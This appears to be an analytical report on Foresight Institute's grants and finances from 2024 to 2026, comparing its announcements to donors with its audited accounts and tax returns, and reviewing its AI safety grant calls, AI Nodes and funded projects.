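Foresight doesn't seem to have published a full progress report for 2024 or 2025. Instead it sent donors short year-end letters and described its grants in newsletters and calls for applications. For 2024, readers can check some of these claims against the audited accounts and the tax return.

### The $1.5 million in AI safety grants

In a letter to donors, Foresight Institute (2024) put "~$1.5M in AI Safety grant funding" first among its achievements that year. A November newsletter by Foresight Institute (2024) has the same figure.

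Foresight Institute's audited accounts list $1,521,588 in expenses for the "AI Safety Program", about 41% of total expenses of $3,749,518. This amount is not labeled as grants in the accounts, and it includes $39,282 in management costs.

The tax return has separate lines for grants. Civic Intelligence's *The Foresight Institute*, a web page with data from the return, has these figures:

| Recipients of grants in 2024 | Amount |
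|---|---|
| US organizations | $778,845 |
| Recipients abroad | $596,000 |
| Individuals in the US | $93,500 |
| Total | $1,468,345 |

This total covers every field but is still about $53,000 less than the AI safety line in the accounts, so at least that much of the line probably paid for something other than grants. The total also includes two payments to US organizations for a "general purpose" rather than research, $20,000 to the Open Collective Foundation and $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Without them, AI safety grants came to at most $1,438,345, and less if the money for individuals included prizes. The figure in the letters is therefore slightly high but roughly right. Foresight wrote both letters before the year ended, so it may have included payments it still expected to make.

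Grantable's *The Foresight Institute*, an entry in a database for grant applicants, lists a much lower total for 2024, $779,000, and no grants for 2023. The $779,000 covers only the 11 US organizations. The zero for 2023 is wrong, because the tax return shows $856,909 in grants and similar payments that year. The AI safety grants whose amounts Foresight had announced by late 2023 add up to far less, $122,682. Foresight may have approved many more in the last weeks of the year, or the tax return's total may include prizes and grants in other fields.

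The nine US research grants in 2024 averaged about $83,000. The largest, $145,419, went to Empiriqal. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, received $107,110, the University of Pennsylvania $100,000, and MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, $70,000. About 41% of the money went to recipients abroad, whom Civic Intelligence doesn't name.

### The rest of the budget

Foresight spent $610,730 on events in 2024 and earned $580,641 from them. It counted six technology workshops in the donor letter but mentioned four in the tax return.

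The accounts do not list nanotechnology spending separately. Foresight spent $32,520 on awards, which include the Feynman Prizes. This is about one forty-seventh of the amount listed for AI safety, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two fields because the accounts list nanotechnology workshops and the staff who run them under other headings.

ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, supplies the totals that Foresight left out of its earlier progress reports:

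| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $501,957 | $402,505 | $99,452 |
| 2021 | $1,599,886 | $1,048,841 | $551,045 |
| 2022 | $2,404,522 | $1,966,829 | $437,693 |
| 2023 | $3,557,013 | $2,623,084 | $933,929 |
| 2024 | $9,356,634 | $3,749,519 | $5,607,115 |

Spending rose by 88% in 2022, so the "unprecedented growth" of that year was real. In its 2023 appeals, Foresight told donors that it had an "unpredictable budget", but it ended the year with about $2.6 million in unrestricted net assets, roughly what it had spent all year. Its income may well have been hard to predict, because it relied on a few large gifts. Still, a donor who knew about the reserve might have thought the need less urgent.

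### What donors chose to pay for

Restricted gifts are better evidence of donors' wishes than total donations, because each donor chose the purpose. At the end of 2024, Foresight Institute held four restricted funds:

| Purpose | Balance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation endowment | $2,027,648 | 48% |
| AI safety | $1,424,369 | 34% |
| Feynman Prizes | $421,984 | 10% |
| Fellowship | $340,865 | 8% |

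These are balances, so they exclude AI safety donations that Foresight had already spent. The Feynman fund is small compared with the first two, but it could pay for prizes at the 2025 level ($5,000 for theory, $5,000 for experiment and $1,000 for a student) for about 38 years.

The endowment was new. In November 2024, Foresight Institute described a plan to raise $20 million for several brain emulation projects at once, so the fund had reached about a tenth of its target. The tax return gives a higher figure for endowments, $2,415,102, and neither document explains the difference. According to the return, all of this is term endowment, which an organization must preserve only until a set date or event.

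Most of the new restricted money came as cryptocurrency. In 2024, Foresight received $4,491,357 in cryptocurrency for AI safety and the endowment, more than half the value of all donations that year. The tax return lists $4,486,088 in cryptocurrency as a single contribution. If that is correct, one gift made up nearly half of the institute's revenue, and the restricted funds mainly reflect what one donor wanted.

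Another figure in the return suggests dependence on large donors. US tax authorities measure how broad a charity's support is over five years by counting only a limited part of each large donor's gifts. Foresight's score fell from 75.7% to 52.9%, still above the one-third needed to qualify as a publicly supported charity.

Foresight's general rule is to sell most donated cryptocurrency quickly, and its board must approve any decision to keep it longer. At the end of 2024 it still held cryptocurrency, mostly Bitcoin, recorded at a cost of $3,035,112, or about a third of its assets. A fall in the price of Bitcoin could reduce how much Foresight can spend.

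Foresight's use of the restricted gifts is harder to trace. In 2024 it recorded meeting donors' conditions on $3,310,257, more than the $3,109,622 it spent on all its programs. The accounts don't break down the $3,310,257 by purpose, and some of the conditions may have been time limits that expired.

### The 2025 calls and the announced $5 million

In November 2024, Foresight Institute added a fourth area, automating research and forecasting, to its AI safety program. It wanted AI tools that could review scientific literature or predict events better than people can, and hoped these would let safety research keep up with AI.

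According to Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the program would give $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across the four areas. Past grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. By about June, the institute was telling newsletter readers, "We give out $5M in grants each year."

Foresight described this plan as an established fact. In 2024, its grants in all fields came to less than a third of $5 million, and its entire budget was less than $5 million. It may have given out much more in 2025, but the latest accounts stop at the end of 2024.

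| Year | What Foresight announced | Grants in its tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 million to $1.2 million a year for AI safety | $856,909 in all fields |
| 2024 | About $1.5 million distributed for AI safety | $1,468,345 in all fields |
| 2025 | $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for AI safety | No figure available |
| 2026 | About $3 million a year for AI safety and science | No figure available |

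Foresight judged applications on five points:

- how much the project could reduce existential risk from AI
- whether it could make real progress within one to three years
- how well it fitted the four areas
- whether the team could do the work
- whether it had a chance of a very large benefit, even if it was likely to fail

Researchers at the 2023 workshop discussed timescales for brain emulation that are longer than the three-year limit, so a project in this area can realistically achieve only an early step within it.

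Foresight excluded "general AI alignment research", reasoning that many other funders already support it. This makes it easier to argue that the program adds to the field, but the program also relies heavily on Foresight's view that the less popular areas are useful.

Foresight soon narrowed the call. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) advises applicants not to send general proposals, which had to meet a "far higher standard", and asks for work on 39 specific topics, such as automated attacks that test a system's security and tools to detect collusion between AI agents. The change made it clearer to applicants what Foresight wanted, but it also made the program less likely to discover good ideas that its staff had not thought of. In 2023, Foresight had even invited proposals that questioned its own choice of areas.

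### Small grants for longevity and nanotechnology

In its late-2024 letter, Foresight Institute promised a new program for biology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. It launched the program in January 2025 for biology and nanotechnology only, perhaps because its AI safety program already covered neurotechnology. The grants were around $10,000 each, had quarterly deadlines, and were meant to test speculative ideas quickly.

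The nanotechnology topics included design and simulation, ways of assembling molecular machines, and studies of what might soon be profitable. A grant of this size, one-thirtieth of a $300,000 AI safety grant, might pay for materials or a few weeks of someone's time. It would cover little of the cost of the large projects that teams proposed at the 2022 workshop.

At about the same time, Foresight also gave $10,000 awards through its events. Kris Ganjam, Ben Moskowitz and Logan Collins won one at a workshop on AI and longevity. They planned to train a model to predict from a cell's shape which of its genes are active.

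### The AI Nodes

In November 2025, Foresight Institute announced that it would open two AI Nodes in early 2026, in San Francisco and Berlin. Grant applicants who wanted to work at a Node would now have priority, and Foresight would accept applicants seeking just funding only in exceptional cases. It would also favor "AI-first" projects, in which AI does most of the work.

Foresight was worried that a few companies were gaining control of the computing power, skilled people and decisions in AI, and it presented the Nodes as an alternative network of independent hubs. The Nodes apply the argument of *Gaming the Future* to buildings and hardware. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, people could also apply for free office space or computing power without a grant.

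In June 2026, Foresight Institute's web page about its Nodes listed seven areas: security, private AI, decentralized and cooperative AI, science and forecasting, neurotechnology, longevity, and molecular nanotechnology. It gave total funding of about $3 million a year, with grants usually between $10,000 and $100,000. Longevity and nanotechnology projects would get the smaller grants but didn't have to show that they reduced risks from AI.

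The announced total was about 40% lower than the $5 million of 2025, and it had to cover two more fields. Foresight doesn't explain the reduction, but some of the budget may have moved to the Nodes' offices and computers. The new rules also changed what a nanotechnologist could apply for. In early 2025, a chemist could ask for a small grant to develop a molecular motor whether or not the project used AI. Under the Node rules, the same chemist would have a better chance if they planned to design the motor with AI and, ideally, to spend time in Berlin or San Francisco.

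The San Francisco Node's opening evening event drew 267 people, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*. By the autumn of 2026, Foresight had also set up a partner Node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

### The autumn 2026 call

The latest call from Foresight Institute closed on October 31, 2026. Its three parts are local computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-first science. The coordination and accountability part includes work on insurance against harm from AI and on independent institutions that could assess AI risks. The AI-first science part includes automated nanotechnology, brain emulation and biostasis, which means preserving a body or organ so that doctors might later revive it.

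Grants were typically $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight gave no yearly total this time. It also required open-source publication, which it had previously only preferred. AI security no longer had its own section, although Foresight still wanted the local computers to be secure and said other areas remained important. Reviews take about three months, so the winners will probably not hear before early 2027.

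Foresight Institute's newest idea is local computing. Its *I. Local Compute* argues that anyone can now download good AI models, but most researchers still rent the computers to run them. It says five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. A researcher who rents from such companies might expose private data, face a sudden price increase or lose access. Foresight therefore wanted proposals for small clusters of computers that ordinary people could own and run at home. Owners might cover some of the cost by selling spare computing time.

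A cluster like this could protect a researcher's data and keep a project going if prices rose. It would do little about the concentration of computing power, because $100,000 is tiny compared with what large companies spend. The link to existential risk is also indirect. Independent researchers could test AI systems without relying on the companies that make them, but people with bad intentions could also use private computers, and nobody could cut them off. Foresight concedes that open computing "can be dangerous in some ways" but argues that centralization has risks too.

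### What the grants have produced

Foresight asked its 2025 grantees to report twice a year on how they used the money and whether they reached their milestones. It should therefore know a good deal about the results, but it has published only some of them.

The clearest result is a report on the state of brain emulation, which Foresight Institute says it funded. The grantee Maximilian Schons began it with two colleagues, and it came out in late 2025 with five authors, including Isaak Freeman, a 2022 Foresight fellow. The project was meant to include a roadmap, so the report may be a late replacement for the roadmap Foresight had hoped to publish in 2024.

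Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, another grantee, published a review of unsolved problems in the security of groups of AI agents, with a classification of possible threats. Both works are surveys, which could help other researchers choose what to work on next but don't in themselves make an AI system safer.

In July 2025, Foresight Institute described five projects it had just funded:

| Project | Lead | Plan |
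|---|---|---|
| Security benchmark | Dawn Song | Test how well AI systems find and exploit real software flaws |
| AI Village | Adam Binksmith | Let the public watch AI agents pursue loosely defined goals over long periods |
| Brain emulation | Philip Shiu | Record groups of about 25 neurons and predict their activity from their structure |
| Agent platform | Richard Mallah | Detect conflicts between AI agents and settle them automatically |
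| Value lock-in | Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu | Stop AI from fixing people's present moral views in place |

Shiu's project shows how an applicant can work within the three-year limit by starting small. Twenty-five neurons are very far from a human brain, but a method that works on them would be real progress. Qiu and He had already collected evidence of AI-driven lock-in and designed a change to language models that might reduce both lock-in and the models' tendency to flatter users. That work is close to the alignment research that Foresight excluded, so Foresight seems to have applied the rule somewhat flexibly.

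Olga Botvinnik, JJ Hales and Karl Pfleger won one of the smaller awards, $10,000, for their idea at a Foresight event in San Francisco and used it for a hackathon. According to Foresight Institute's *New tech tree for secure AI* (2025), the participants put 36 datasets about aging on a public website for AI developers, so outsiders can check the result. The datasets' value will depend on whether researchers learn anything from them.

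### The argument from two Nobel Prizes

In its late-2024 letter asking for money, Foresight Institute wrote, "Our track record speaks for itself". As evidence, it cited two winners of its Feynman Prize who later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry: Fraser Stoddart in 2016 and David Baker in 2024. Stoddart had received the Feynman Prize in 2007.

The letter doesn't give the total number of Feynman Prize winners, which a donor would need to judge this record. In 2024, Foresight gave one prize for theory, one for experiment and one to a student. If it had chosen two senior winners every year from 1993 to 2024, there would be 64, and about 3% of them would have won a Nobel. The true figure depends on how many prizes Foresight gave in the early years and how often people shared them.

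Even 3% is far higher than the rate among chemists in general, so the judges are probably good at recognizing important work, though they missed some of it. By Foresight's count, only two of the six people who shared the two Nobel Prizes had won the Feynman Prize. One of the other four was Ben Feringa, who built molecular motors, the kind of work the prize is meant to reward.

Foresight offers no evidence that the Feynman Prize helped Stoddart or Baker toward their later discoveries. The prize rewards work already done, and $5,000 would not change much in a large laboratory, though the award may bring attention or encouragement.

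Foresight used this argument to raise money for grants to scientists with new, untested ideas. Choosing among them is harder than choosing among people with famous results. Foresight could learn how well it chooses by following its grantees for several years and comparing them with the applicants it almost funded.
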